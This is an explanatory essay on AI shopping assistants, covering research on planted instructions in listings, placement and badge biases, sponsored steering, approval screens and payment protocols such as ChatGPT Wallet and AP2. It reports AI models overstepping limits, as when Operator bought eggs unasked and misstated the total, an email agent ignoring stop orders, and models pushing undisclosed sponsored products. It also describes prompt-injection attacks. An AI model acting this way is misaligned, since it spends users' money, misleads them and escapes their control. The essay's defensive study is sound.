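A language model receives the user's request and the contents of a web page as one sequence of text, and has to determine which parts to follow. Anyone who can write a product listing, review or email that the assistant will read can therefore try to give it instructions, including ones unrelated to the user's request. An assistant that follows them might buy from the wrong seller, send money or enter personal data in a form.

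*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) measured how well AI assistants resisted planted instructions in a market that Microsoft simulated. Assistants acting for customers dealt with AI agents acting for restaurants and building contractors, and some businesses planted instructions in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost entirely unaffected. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted, although more forceful instructions had some success with Gemini. With GPT-4o and two small open models, the instructions often diverted every payment to the business that had planted them.

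All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current leading assistants may well resist better. But the test used fixed texts, and an attacker who kept rewriting a text until it worked would probably succeed more often. Even if assistants resisted 99.9% of the time, a million encounters with such texts would still lead to about a thousand successful attacks.

Some protections mark outside text so that the model treats it as information, not orders. Others check each proposed action against the user's request or predict its consequences before allowing it. Yang and colleagues found that protection against planted instructions doesn't necessarily help with deceptive design. Spotlighting, which separates outside text from trusted instructions, only reduced successful deceptions on TrickyArena from 29.5% to 26.1% of single-deception runs. A deception such as a warranty in the basket contains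 no instructions for it to separate. VIGIL, which verifies actions before committing to them, cut successful deceptions in the imitation shop from 37.5% to 9.5%, but the assistant then completed only 10.2% of its tasks.

Providers can also limit the damage an assistant can do if it follows planted instructions. For example, an assistant using ChatGPT Wallet never sees the user's card number, so it cannot reveal it, and it cannot pay without the user's approval. These measures do little for registrations and emails, which need no card. For those, OpenAI's advice that developers have the assistant ask before it submits anything matters more.

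### What sways an assistant's choice

An assistant can follow its user's instructions and still choose products based on irrelevant details. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built an imitation shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They asked Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to pick a good one for a typical person. For each of eight product types, they generated 500 layouts, randomly assigning positions and labels and making small random changes to prices, ratings and review counts. If a model consistently chose products more or less often when they had a certain position or label, that position or label must therefore have been the cause.

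They summarised each model's choices with a standard formula from economics:

*chance of choosing a product = e^(its score) ÷ the sum of e^(score) for all eight products*

A product's score is the sum of the weights of its features. For Claude Sonnet 4, being in the top row added 1.224, which made the model about 3.4 times (e^1.224) as likely to choose a product there as an identical one directly below. The ratio was 2.8 for GPT-4.1 and 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026), a later study of how sellers could exploit such habits, reports that the top half of the page won 77% of choices across the three model families. The weights imply 77% for Claude Sonnet 4, but about 74% for GPT-4.1 and 59% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

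Labels also affected what the models chose. If a model had a 10% chance of choosing a product, a "Sponsored" label lowered that chance to between 7.9% and 8.9%, while an "Overall Pick" badge from the shop raised it to between 19.9% and 42.6%. With the badge, a seller could charge 65% to 138% more without assistants buying the product less often. Whoever awards such badges would have considerable power over what assistants buy.

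The position effect persisted when the researchers told the models to ignore position, and when they replaced the page with a plain list of product data. Sellers could also increase sales by rewording product descriptions. When an AI agent rewrote one product's description in each category, without inventing features, the rewritten products' share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the model. Three quarters of the rewrites made no significant difference, but one phone case gained 23.6 points.

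The request in this experiment was deliberately vague, so the model had to choose between similar products without any stated preferences. More specific requests would probably reduce the effect of position. Still, when products differed only in price and the difference was small, GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheapest about 9% of the time.

How quickly an offer arrived was the strongest influence in Microsoft's simulated market. The models accepted the first offer they received in 60% to 100% of cases, and in most settings they almost never accepted the third. A business's place in the search results hardly affected GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had both favoured the top row in Allouah and colleagues' shop. Position effects seem to depend on how the options reach the assistant. When offers arrive as messages, it can accept one before seeing the others.

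Taking the first of several equal offers does no harm. But Bansal and colleagues also found that giving assistants 100 search results instead of 3 reduced customers' total benefit, the value of what they got minus what they paid, by 4.3% with GPT-4o and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they could see. This weakens the argument that assistants will compare forty insurance policies because they don't get bored.

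Newer models may be less sensitive to the order of options but still respond to claims of popularity. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) found that reordering the options changed Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by at most two percentage points in two of the settings tested. But adding a claim such as "Sold 50k+ units" to a shopping task reduced the tested models' accuracy by 18.5 to 24.5 points.

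In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured how much such claims are worth to a seller. They showed a model two equivalent pairs of headphones, added a sentence to one description, and raised that pair's price until the model chose it only half the time. The price increase is the sentence's value. For GPT-4o, "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers" was worth 12.9%, or about $17 on a $130 pair. "Recommended by audio experts" was worth 19.8%, and "Only a few left in stock" was worth 1.6%.

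GPT-4o would pay 22.3% more for headphones described as "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" than for ones described as "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", although the two descriptions state the same fact. Paying extra for a popular product can be reasonable, because popularity is some evidence of quality, but that can't justify this difference. The results varied widely between models, and the best-seller claim raised the price Claude Sonnet would pay by only 1.8%. Several of the models were old by October 2026, so the method will probably be more useful than the particular prices.

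### The provider's own interest

A provider that takes a percentage of each sale earns more when users buy more expensive things, even if every merchant pays the same rate. With a 10% commission, steering a user from a $200 flight to a $400 one costs the user an extra $200 and earns the provider an extra $20. If only some merchants pay, the provider also gains by favouring them. It could do this by instructing the model, choosing which shops to connect, or training the model to raise revenue.

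Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested how 23 models respond to such an instruction. They offered the models a cheap flight and a sponsored one at nearly twice the price, and suggested, but did not require, that the models favour the sponsoring airlines. Eighteen of the models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 28%. On average, models recommended it to 64.1% of users whose messages suggested they were well off and 48.6% of those who seemed poorer.

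Wu and colleagues also had users ask for a flight with a particular airline that was not a sponsor. GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative in 88% of these cases, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so in all of them. Across the models, about 65% of the replies that mentioned the alternative did not disclose that it was sponsored. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended sponsored flights least often among the leading models, but it failed to disclose the sponsorship nearly every time. In a separate test, GPT-5.1 recommended a sponsored predatory loan in 71% of cases.

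Developers train models to follow the instructions of the company deploying them, so Wu and colleagues were partly measuring obedience. Their results show what could happen if a provider asked its assistant to favour sponsors, and are not evidence that any provider does. However, telling a model to put the customer first did not reliably solve the problem. GPT-5.1 often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time even when told to consider only the customer's interests.

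Users may be able to protect themselves quite easily by first asking for a neutral comparison table. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the flight experiment with ten open models and two older OpenAI models. When the user made this request, sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% in the open models and from 53.0% to zero in OpenAI's. But the user has to think of asking, and someone who has told an assistant to keep the cupboards stocked is unlikely to request a table for each item.

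OpenAI began introducing advertisements into ChatGPT in early 2026. David Dugan, who runs its advertising business, describes the company's principles as "answer independence, privacy, and user control", according to the marketing blog Goodie, which adds that sponsored placements appear below the answer, not within it. That separation helps someone reading an answer, but it helps less when the assistant makes the purchase, because the user may see only the receipt. The main concern then is whether payments from merchants can affect which product the assistant picks. OpenAI currently has less reason than Meta to allow this, since it takes no share of ChatGPT Wallet sales, while Meta plans to take a cut of Muse's transactions.

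Outsiders would struggle to check such promises without seeing the provider's records and its instructions to the model. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) raises the same worry about political questions, where a model could favour whichever party had paid the company or suited its owner. Wu and colleagues note that US regulators already treat a ranking as potentially deceptive if it looks objective but secretly depends on payment. A legal duty of loyalty to the user would go further.

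### Whether people would do better

People fall for deceptive pages too, or shops would have little reason to build them. Assistants also have some advantages. GPT-5.1 ignored almost every pop-up, the models in Allouah and colleagues' simulated shop were less likely to choose sponsored products, and low-stock warnings had little effect on any model Buecheler and colleagues tested. An assistant can check every basket without getting tired, and when a provider adds a defence like Veer, all its users benefit.

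It is hard to say whether these advantages outweigh the failures, because none of the five experiments on deceptive pages and product choice described in detail above had people do the same tasks. Allouah and colleagues note that human shoppers also favour the top of the page and respond to badges, and that the models were about as sensitive to price as people are. But the models differed so much from one another in how strongly they reacted that most of them must also differ from people.

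*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) comes closest to providing a human baseline. In the study, 2,012 regular readers chose an e-book from a real catalogue in which a randomly selected fifth of the titles were secretly sponsored.

| How participants chose | Share choosing a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books higher | 22.4% |
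| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% |

Random choice would have given 20%, so a high place in the search results barely affected people. But a place in the top row made Claude Sonnet 4 more than three times as likely to choose a product. The comparison is loose because readers have their own tastes in books, whereas the models were shopping for a stranger with no stated preferences. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that assistants resist placement better than people do.

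The same experiment also suggests that requiring the user's approval is weak protection against a biased provider. Participants made every choice themselves, and most still took a sponsored book when the chatbot promoted one. Only 22.3% of that group reported noticing any bias, and the labels made no statistically significant difference to participants' choices. The harm may have been small, since the books were free and participants who had been persuaded were about as likely as the others to keep theirs when offered a dollar instead. With a loan or a year's contract, the same persuasion could cost much more. The user's approval works better against an added donation, which is visible in the basket, than against advice from an assistant the user trusts.

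Sellers can also exploit weaknesses shared by everyone using the same model. A seller can cheaply test hundreds of descriptions on that model and publish the one that works best. Buecheler and colleagues scored nine sales claims this way and retested the winner. Its value, measured as a share of the product's price, was 13.3 percentage points higher than the average claim's. The advantage may not last, because updates can change how a model chooses. One update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row of the page to the top row.

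## When an assistant should stop and ask

An approval step requires the user to accept a particular action before the assistant carries it out. Most current products rely on one for purchases. How much the step protects the user depends on what the screen shows, how often it appears, and whether the assistant can act without approval.

### What makes an approval real

Suppose an assistant has found the pottery class and asks, "Shall I go ahead?" A user who taps "yes" has had no chance to check what they agreed to. To do that, they need to see what they are buying or submitting, the total including fees, any recurring charges, and who will receive the money or data. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs, concludes that a bare "Allow this action?" leaves users essentially guessing. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of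 software practitioners, suggests that prompts should also show whether the user can recover from the action. For a purchase, that might be "refundable until Friday".

The user must also be able to refuse, and the assistant must respect the refusal. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that AI agents look for another way to do a task when someone denies a request. This helps if the user disliked one studio's price, but not if the user no longer wants to take a class. With separate buttons for "not this one" and "stop", the user could tell the assistant which they mean.

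Finally, the user needs time to review the purchase. If the user doesn't answer, the assistant should not buy. A countdown that ended in a purchase would treat silence as consent, much as a free trial does when it turns into a paid plan.

### The Operator grocery order

In the best-known failure of an approval step, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler, whose account the NZ Herald republished, asked OpenAI's Operator to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". He gave it an address and logged in to several grocery services, without thinking about the credit cards saved there.

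Operator found eggs for $5.99 on Mercato, a site with a $20 minimum order. Fowler told Operator it could add more eggs to check the final price, but it moved on to Instacart. Fowler walked away from the computer and a few minutes later got a phone alert from the credit card app about a purchase.

The eggs cost $13.19. Delivery added $7.99, service fees $4, a priority fee $3, a tip $3 and a bag 25 cents, for a total of $31.43, which Operator reported as $19.68. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* dates the order to 7 February 2025. Fowler had asked Operator only to find eggs, so it had no authority to buy any.

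OpenAI had said that Operator would ask for confirmation before any significant or irreversible action, including a purchase. The company told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. It was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", and had begun work on stricter confirmation requirements and on detecting ambiguous situations where the model should ask. "Occasionally" suggests that Fowler's was not the only missed confirmation, but OpenAI did not say how often this happened.

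OpenAI's statement did not identify the cause, but the confirmation evidently depended on the model asking for it, and the saved card worked even if the model didn't ask. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a similar failure with email. A safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her inbox and did not stop when told to. A payment system that won't pay until the user approves is safer because it does not rely on the model to follow an instruction.

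Fowler's other test shows why the figures on an approval screen should come from the merchant. Operator reported an internet plan for $13 a month, but it had missed a minus sign, and the plan actually cost $13 less than the current $68. An approval based on that summary would have been for the wrong price. When Fowler asked for the full price, Operator gave the right total and said it would rise by $16 after an introductory period.

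### How ChatGPT Wallet asks

ChatGPT Wallet makes approval a condition of payment. Pogorelec (2026), in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*, and Constantin describe the process:

1. The user adds a card once.
2. The assistant prepares a purchase.
3. The user reviews the items, the total and the card that will pay.
4. The user approves with Face ID, a fingerprint or a similar check.
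5. The card network issues a payment token with its own number, security code and expiry date.
6. The merchant charges the token, and the charge reaches the real card. A record remains of what the user allowed the assistant to buy.

The token does not exist until the user approves, so an assistant that forgot to ask could not pay through Wallet. This fixes the weakness in Operator, but only for payments through Wallet. Operator charged Fowler's eggs to a card saved at Instacart. Dots can now sign in to websites through a password manager, so they may also reach accounts with saved cards. Unless OpenAI blocks those cards separately, the user is again protected only if the assistant asks.

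A fingerprint shows who approved a purchase, but not whether they read the review screen. If that screen lists only the items, the total and the card, a $1.99 trial that renews at $45 a month will look like a $1.99 purchase.

OpenAI plans to allow purchases within preset limits, which would end this review of each order. Steele reports that the company expects to add stronger safeguards, including biometric checks and clear records of what the user authorised.

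### A rule for asking

An approval step is worth having if it prevents more loss than it costs in attention. Four quantities determine whether it does:

- *p* is the chance that the assistant has made an error.
- *L* is the loss from that error that the user cannot recover.
- *d* is the chance that the user notices the error on the approval screen and refuses.
- *c* is the cost of interrupting the user.

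If the assistant doesn't ask, the average loss is *p × L*. If it does ask, the user catches a share *d* of the errors, which leaves an average loss of *(1 − d) × p × L*, plus the interruption. Asking is therefore better when *(1 − d) × p × L + c* is less than *p × L*, which simplifies to:

*d × p × L > c*

The figures in the following table are invented. In them, an interruption costs 50 cents, the value of 75 seconds of attention at $24 an hour.

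| Transaction | *p* | *L* | *d* | *d × p × L* | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refundable grocery order | 5% | $4 | 0.6 | $0.12 | No |
| Non-refundable flight | 3% | $300 | 0.8 | $7.20 | Yes |
| Annual gym plan, shown as "$10 today" | 2% | $120 | 0.1 | $0.24 | No |
| Annual gym plan, shown as "$120 over 12 months" | 2% | $120 | 0.7 | $1.68 | Yes |

An assistant signing a user up for a gym might choose an annual plan by mistake. If the confirmation screen hides the yearly commitment, the user will rarely notice the mistake, and the prompt isn't worth the interruption. The sensible response is to show the commitment on the screen and keep asking.

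The cost of interrupting a user varies widely. In an experiment by Yan, people who had to approve 18 actions took 142 seconds to do so, or about 8 seconds each. At $24 an hour, that is 5 cents per approval, so even the grocery order would be worth a prompt. Eight seconds is realistic for someone already looking at the chat, but someone in a meeting loses more time. The cost also includes anything the user misses by answering late. If a television is $100 cheaper for two hours at night and the user has an even chance of sleeping through the prompt, asking costs $50 on average. In such cases, it is better for the user to set limits in advance.

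The rule leaves out the harm of blocking a correct action. In Yan's experiment, people who reviewed each action individually blocked about one in 17 of the actions their tasks required, letting through 94.1%. Blocking a grocery order does little harm, but blocking the cancellation of an unwanted subscription could mean paying for another year.

Asking only when the stakes justify it is a form of what *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* calls risk-adaptive screening. The May 2026 review described this as the only approach claimed to combine few interruptions with high security, and found no commercial product that used it.

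### Approval fatigue

Users who see too many prompts may stop reading them, a problem researchers call approval fatigue. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) surveyed 16 users of AI agents before an experiment. Only three said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to make the prompts go away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with AI agents and computer files. In 80 of them, the agent acted under automatic approval, which some users switch on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

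This evidence comes mostly from programming and other computer work, where an agent may need permission every few seconds. A shopper who buys five things a week would see far fewer prompts. But an assistant that also asked before each login, message and form could prompt them about as often.

Frequent prompts lower *d*. Suppose a traveller who sees one prompt a day would catch a wrong flight 80% of the time, and one who sees thirty a day would catch it 20% of the time. For the flight in the table, the 29 extra prompts reduce the value of asking from $7.20 to $1.80, a loss of $5.40 on top of the interruptions themselves. An assistant that weighed each grocery prompt separately would miss this loss.

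Showing people fewer prompts doesn't necessarily make them more careful. Yan had 113 US adults, none of them in the software industry, supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the tasks required. One group was asked to approve each action. In the second, an AI model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participant. The third group wrote its own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

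| | Approved every action | Model referred some | Wrote own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approved $12 travel insurance when asked | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Approved $25 lounge pass when asked | 32% | 39% | 61% |

The group that saw the most prompts blocked the most unrequested actions. People who wrote rules blocked the fewest, mainly because they chose "ask" for 81% of their rules and then usually said yes. They may have assumed that any action they were asked about had already passed a check, but the experiment did not test this. Yan recruited extra people for the rules group after the random assignment, so the comparison is slightly weaker than a fully randomised one.

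These results don't disprove approval fatigue, because the session lasted only about 11 minutes and habits of clicking "yes" may take weeks to form. They suggest that cutting the number of prompts won't help much unless the remaining ones make people look at what they are approving.

The experiment also gives a rough idea of *d*. Among people who were asked to approve every action, about 65% refused the unrequested insurance. Some of the others may have noticed it and wanted it, which is more likely with insurance than with a flight on the wrong date. No real money was at stake, and people may pay closer attention when they are spending their own.

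An assistant can interrupt the user less often, without hiding anything, by asking them to approve a whole plan at once. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) develops a related design, in which the approval screen organises the evidence around the combined effect of the assistant's actions. In Wagman's example of the failed holiday, the parents could have reviewed the flights, hotel and baggage together, and might have noticed the wrong weekend. But the airline's counter-offer, which dropped the checked bags, would have arrived after they approved the plan, so the assistant would have had to ask again.

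### Rare, large losses

An assistant that follows a rule based on averages can make bad decisions about rare disasters. Suppose a wrong answer on an insurance form costs the user $20,000, the assistant makes that mistake once in 100,000 forms, and the user would catch it half the time if asked. Asking then saves an average of 10 cents per form, which is too little to justify an interruption under the rule, so the assistant would submit the form without asking.

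It is very hard to show that an error is that rare. If a provider checks 1,000 forms and finds no mistakes, it can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3 in 1,000. At that rate, asking would save $30 per form, so 1,000 correct forms don't justify skipping the prompt. Past performance is even less useful when someone is trying to deceive the assistant, because an attacker can target the most expensive transactions.

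Average losses are also a better guide for companies than for households. An insurer with a million customers can absorb a few $20,000 losses, but a family that suffers one may be unable to pay its rent. An assistant should therefore always ask when the amount at stake exceeds a fixed threshold, however unlikely an error seems. These prompts should look different from everyday ones, perhaps by making the user type the amount, so that users don't approve them out of habit.

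### Recognising a risky step

An assistant has to recognise that its next click matters before it can ask at the right moment. This is easy for a Wallet purchase, because no payment can happen without a token. Registrations, messages and declarations have no such requirement, so software has to predict what a button will do.

Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *WebGuard*, tested how well AI models do this. Trained annotators explored 193 real websites in 22 fields and sorted 4,939 actions into three levels:

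- **Safe** actions have only trivial effects that the user can undo immediately, such as searching or typing a review without posting it.
- **Low-risk** actions have minor, reversible effects on the user alone, such as adding an item to a basket.
- **High-risk** actions may be irreversible, affect other people, or carry legal or financial risk. Examples include sending an email and scheduling a test drive.

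The models saw a web page and a proposed action, and had to predict the action's risk level. OpenAI's o3 recognised 26–51% of high-risk actions, depending on the set of websites and the form in which it saw the page. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and generally weaker model, recognised 56–80%, so general ability was a poor predictor of performance on this task. Zheng and colleagues then trained a small open model on their labelled examples, which raised its rate from 14–22% to 67–90%. It did worst on social and entertainment sites, which were not in its training data.

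All these models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and current ones probably do better, but some of the mistakes are still instructive. Models labelled a "Checkout" button high-risk, though clicking it would not necessarily place an order. They also flagged intermediate steps in a passport application, though only the final submission carried the risk. Stopping at these points would add prompts without protecting the user.

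Errors can get through either because the assistant doesn't ask for approval or because the user approves without paying attention. If an assistant recognises 80% of the steps that need approval, and its user refuses 65% of the wrong ones it asks about, the approval step catches only 52% of the errors. A better approval screen would not help with the 20% of steps where the assistant doesn't ask.

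### Pausing for a choice

An approval screen can show that the assistant chose a wrong item, but it may not show a better one that the assistant passed over. *Morae* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem with blind and low-vision people, who often cannot see what else is on the page. Four participants spent a week using a web assistant for their own tasks. The assistant reported completing 484 tasks but had completed only 189 correctly.

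In 182 of the failures, the assistant had made a choice that should have been the user's. In 107 of these cases the request left out details such as a travel date, and in the other 75 several options fitted equally well. One person asked for the cheapest sparkling water, and the assistant picked one of several at the same price without mentioning their flavours or ratings. Follow-up interviews on a sample of the tasks showed that participants had not known about other valid options in 95% of the cases where the assistant had acted without clarifying what they wanted.

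Peng and colleagues built Morae to pause at these points. At each step, its model generates questions about whether the request is incomplete or more than one option fits, then answers them using the page and the user's instruction. If the user has a choice to make, Morae gathers the details needed to compare the options, pauses, and presents them in a form a screen reader can navigate. Otherwise it continues.

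On tasks that needed a pause, Morae stopped at exactly the right step 65.6% of the time, compared with 50.8% for Operator. About four in ten of each system's pauses were premature or unnecessary. On tasks that needed no pause, Operator succeeded 55.5% of the time, compared with 44.8% for Morae. Morae's extra questions therefore helped on tasks that involved a real choice but probably made it less successful on the others.

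Ten other blind and low-vision people then tried both Morae and Operator, and all preferred Morae. On average, they made 4.0 choices that matched their preferences with Morae, compared with 3.0 with Operator, but took 129 seconds per task instead of 87. At $24 an hour, the extra 42 seconds cost about 28 cents. That seems worthwhile for choosing groceries, but perhaps not for turning off a calendar notification. One participant was happy to let the assistant proceed alone and suggested letting users set how often it pauses.

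The systems are old and the studies small, but the problem of unseen options will probably persist in newer systems. Participants also found Operator's results hard to check because it showed its browser as a stream of images that their screen readers could not read. An approval step gives blind users no real control if the information they need to check appears only in an image.

### Showing what the form will do

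A malicious page can also mislead the user through the approval prompt. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to save a bank transfer as a draft. The page has one button, labelled "Save draft", but hidden fields make the form send 5,000 to a criminal's account. If the approval prompt takes its wording from the button, it asks the user to approve "Save draft", and the user has no reason to refuse.

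Their alternative, the Verifiable Action Card, describes what the form will do:

1. Before the assistant submits anything, ordinary code in the browser reads the form's destination, recipient and amount, and any file it will upload. The AI model writes none of this description.
2. The code compares these details with the user's instruction. It flags an outside recipient or an amount that the user never mentioned, and any submission at all if the user asked only for information.
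3. The browser shows the details in its own interface, which the web page cannot alter. "Deny" is the default choice.
4. If the user approves, the code checks the outgoing request and cancels it if the recipient or amount has changed.

Irshad and colleagues tested the card on 24 scenarios, 13 of them attacks, with five AI models. Attacks succeeded in 78% of trials without an approval step, in 72% with a prompt based on the button's label, and in none with the card. The card only slightly reduced the share of legitimate tasks that assistants completed, from 80% without any approval step to 78%.

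In the test, a program rather than a person played the user and refused every action the card flagged, so the zero means the card detected every attack the assistants attempted. If real users approved about a third of the flagged actions, as people in Yan's experiment did with the insurance, roughly a quarter of the attacks would succeed. A prominent warning should produce more refusals than Yan's neutral prompts, but only a study with people can show how many more.

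The card also has gaps that matter for ordinary purchases. It identifies amounts by field names such as "price" and "total", so it might miss an amount on a page that uses an obscure name. Renewal terms usually appear in a page's text, not in the form, and the card has no entry for them. It would correctly show that a gym plan costs $10 today but omit the $110 in later charges. It also can't detect when the user wanted a different class at the same studio and price.

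### Whether approval leaves anything to delegate

An assistant that needs approval for every purchase saves little time when someone reorders a familiar product. Many shops already let customers do that with one click, and looking at the approval screen takes about as long.

The objection is much weaker when most of the work comes before the final click. In Peng and colleagues' follow-up sessions, blind and low-vision participants took 42 seconds per task with an assistant and 217 seconds with a screen reader alone. Adding the 8 seconds that Yan's participants spent on each approval would still leave most of that saving. The assistant was unreliable, and participants completed 40% of tasks with it and 25% without it. A more accurate assistant would strengthen the case for delegation, even with an approval step.

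The comparison with a checkout button also understates the assistant's influence, because a button doesn't choose what goes into the basket. In a study by Salvi and colleagues, most readers exposed to a persuasive chatbot took a sponsored book, although they made the final choice themselves. An assistant that asks every time can therefore be both more useful and more dangerous than a checkout button.

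For now, many people may prefer that an assistant ask before spending their money. In Yan's experiment, 31 of the 35 people who wrote their own rules chose "ask" for spending.

Companies should be careful about treating a long run of approvals as evidence that users trust the assistant. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. A user who has approved 200 grocery orders may have checked all of them or none. Cancellations and returns would help a provider judge which is more likely. If the user approves every order but returns one in twenty, the approval step isn't catching the mistakes. If the user rarely cancels or returns an order, the provider has better grounds for offering to stop asking about groceries, though not about flights.

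## Spending limits, payment tokens and signed instructions

Standing permission lets an assistant act within limits the user sets in advance, without asking for approval each time. For example, a user might tell it to "spend up to $80 a week at this supermarket" or "buy this filter when it falls below $30." Because the user doesn't review each purchase, the limits have to prevent the mistakes the user might have caught on an approval screen.

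A user can simply tell the assistant the limits. In tests by Huang and colleagues, assistants with full instructions broke the limits in only 1.3% of runs. But at that rate, 13 of every thousand purchases would break them, and a deceptive page could raise the figure.

Alternatively, software outside the assistant can enforce the limits. A payment company's code can block every charge above a ceiling, whatever the assistant has read or concluded. This works even if an attacker controls the assistant completely, as long as the assistant has no other way to pay, such as using a card saved at a shop, which is how Fowler's eggs were bought.

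Limits enforced in this way also put a figure on the worst case:

*largest possible loss = total budget, or ceiling per purchase × number of purchases allowed, whichever is smaller*

If a user lets an assistant buy one filter a month for a year, at up to $29.99 each, the user can lose at most $359.88. Adding a total budget of $300 lowers that maximum to $300.

### A token for one checkout

OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol restricts what a merchant can charge. The user first saves a card in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* describes what happens when the user buys something:

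1. OpenAI sends the card details to the merchant's payment company, with an "allowance" that states how the merchant may use them.
2. The payment company returns a payment token.
3. OpenAI passes the token to the merchant when it completes the order.
4. The merchant charges the token as it would any other payment.

The allowance specifies one merchant, one checkout session, a maximum amount, a currency and an expiry time. It must also include a reason, and the specification allows only "one_time". The Agentic Commerce Protocol's own reference page, *Delegate payment*, shows the same fields. Adyen can also issue these tokens, as Stripe does, and describes the service in *Agentic Payments integration with ACP checkout flow*.

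Someone who stole the token for a $60 pottery class could not spend it at another shop, and the studio could not use it to charge $75. But the token's maximum normally comes from the checkout total, not from the user. If the studio's page has added its $12 protection plan to the basket, the total and the maximum are both $72. The token's allowance has no field for the items, the user's own spending limit or the user's request.

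This matters less if the user approves the basket, as OpenAI's specification assumes. For purchases without approval, OpenAI would need other software to compare the basket with the user's limits before it requested a token. The token alone cannot enforce a standing permission, because it covers only one purchase.

The design reduces the risk of paying twice. Each request for a token carries an identifying key, so OpenAI can resend the request if the reply is lost without creating a second token. The key would not stop an assistant from opening a new checkout and booking the class again, since the new checkout would get its own token.

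### Signed records of limits and baskets

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, can enforce limits that the user has set. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, added purchases made while the user is away, such as buying concert tickets the moment they go on sale. Google announced in *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* that the alliance, an industry association that creates open standards, would take over further development.

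AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent planted instructions, so the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* treats every language model involved, including the user's own assistant, as a potential attacker. The specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, requires ordinary code to carry out every check.

The checks rely on signed instructions, called "mandates" in the protocol. The signer uses a secret key to add a digital signature, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it. If someone changes a price or a product after signing, verification fails.

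A purchase instruction shows the merchant what the assistant may buy, and a payment instruction shows the payment companies how much it may spend and from which card. Each can be "open", which sets limits for a future order, or "closed", which covers one particular basket. A user who is present approves the closed instructions directly, much as with ChatGPT Wallet, while standing permission requires open ones. The law firm FBT Gibbons uses the names from the protocol's first version, "Intent" and "Cart" mandates.

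Version 0.2 defines limits on products, quantities, merchants, cards, dates, payment size, purchase frequency and total spending. It has no built-in limit for refund terms or contract length, so a $10 limit on each payment would not stop an assistant from signing a year's gym contract at $10 a month. Companies can define extra limits, and software that does not recognise a limit must treat the purchase as having failed it.

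### A standing order for a filter

Suppose a filter costs $38 and the user says, "Buy this filter when it falls below $30." Under AP2, the order would go as follows:

1. The assistant drafts two open instructions. The purchase instruction lists the filter's product number, a quantity of one and the permitted shops. The payment instruction sets a ceiling of $29.99. Both name the assistant's public key, so no other program can use them.
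2. A screen that no language model controls shows the drafts to the user, who approves them with a fingerprint or similar check. The software behind the screen signs them, and the user can leave.
3. The price falls to $27. The assistant fills a basket, and the merchant signs a record of its contents and price.
4. The assistant writes two closed instructions for this basket and signs them with its own key. Both contain a hash of the merchant's record, a short code calculated from the record that would change if anyone altered it. Nobody can then use the instructions for a different basket.
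5. The assistant sends the open and closed payment instructions to the company that supplies the card details, such as a digital wallet. That company checks the signatures and the ceiling, then issues a payment token. The card network may check them too.
6. The assistant sends the token and the purchase instructions to the merchant. The merchant checks that the basket holds one filter with the right product number and that the user listed this shop. It then requests payment.
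7. The merchant's payment processor checks that the payment belongs to this basket, and takes the money.
8. The merchant and the processor each sign a receipt.

If the merchant cannot tell whether the basket meets the user's limits, it can send the order back for the user to approve.

The wallet company enforces the price limit, and the merchant enforces the choice of product. The merchant is not an ideal judge of whether the product is right, because it profits from the sale, but the signed records would later expose a merchant that let the wrong product through. Dividing the checks this way also means the merchant doesn't need to see the $29.99 limit. This helps the buyer, because a shop that knows its customers will pay $29.99 has less reason to drop its price to $27.

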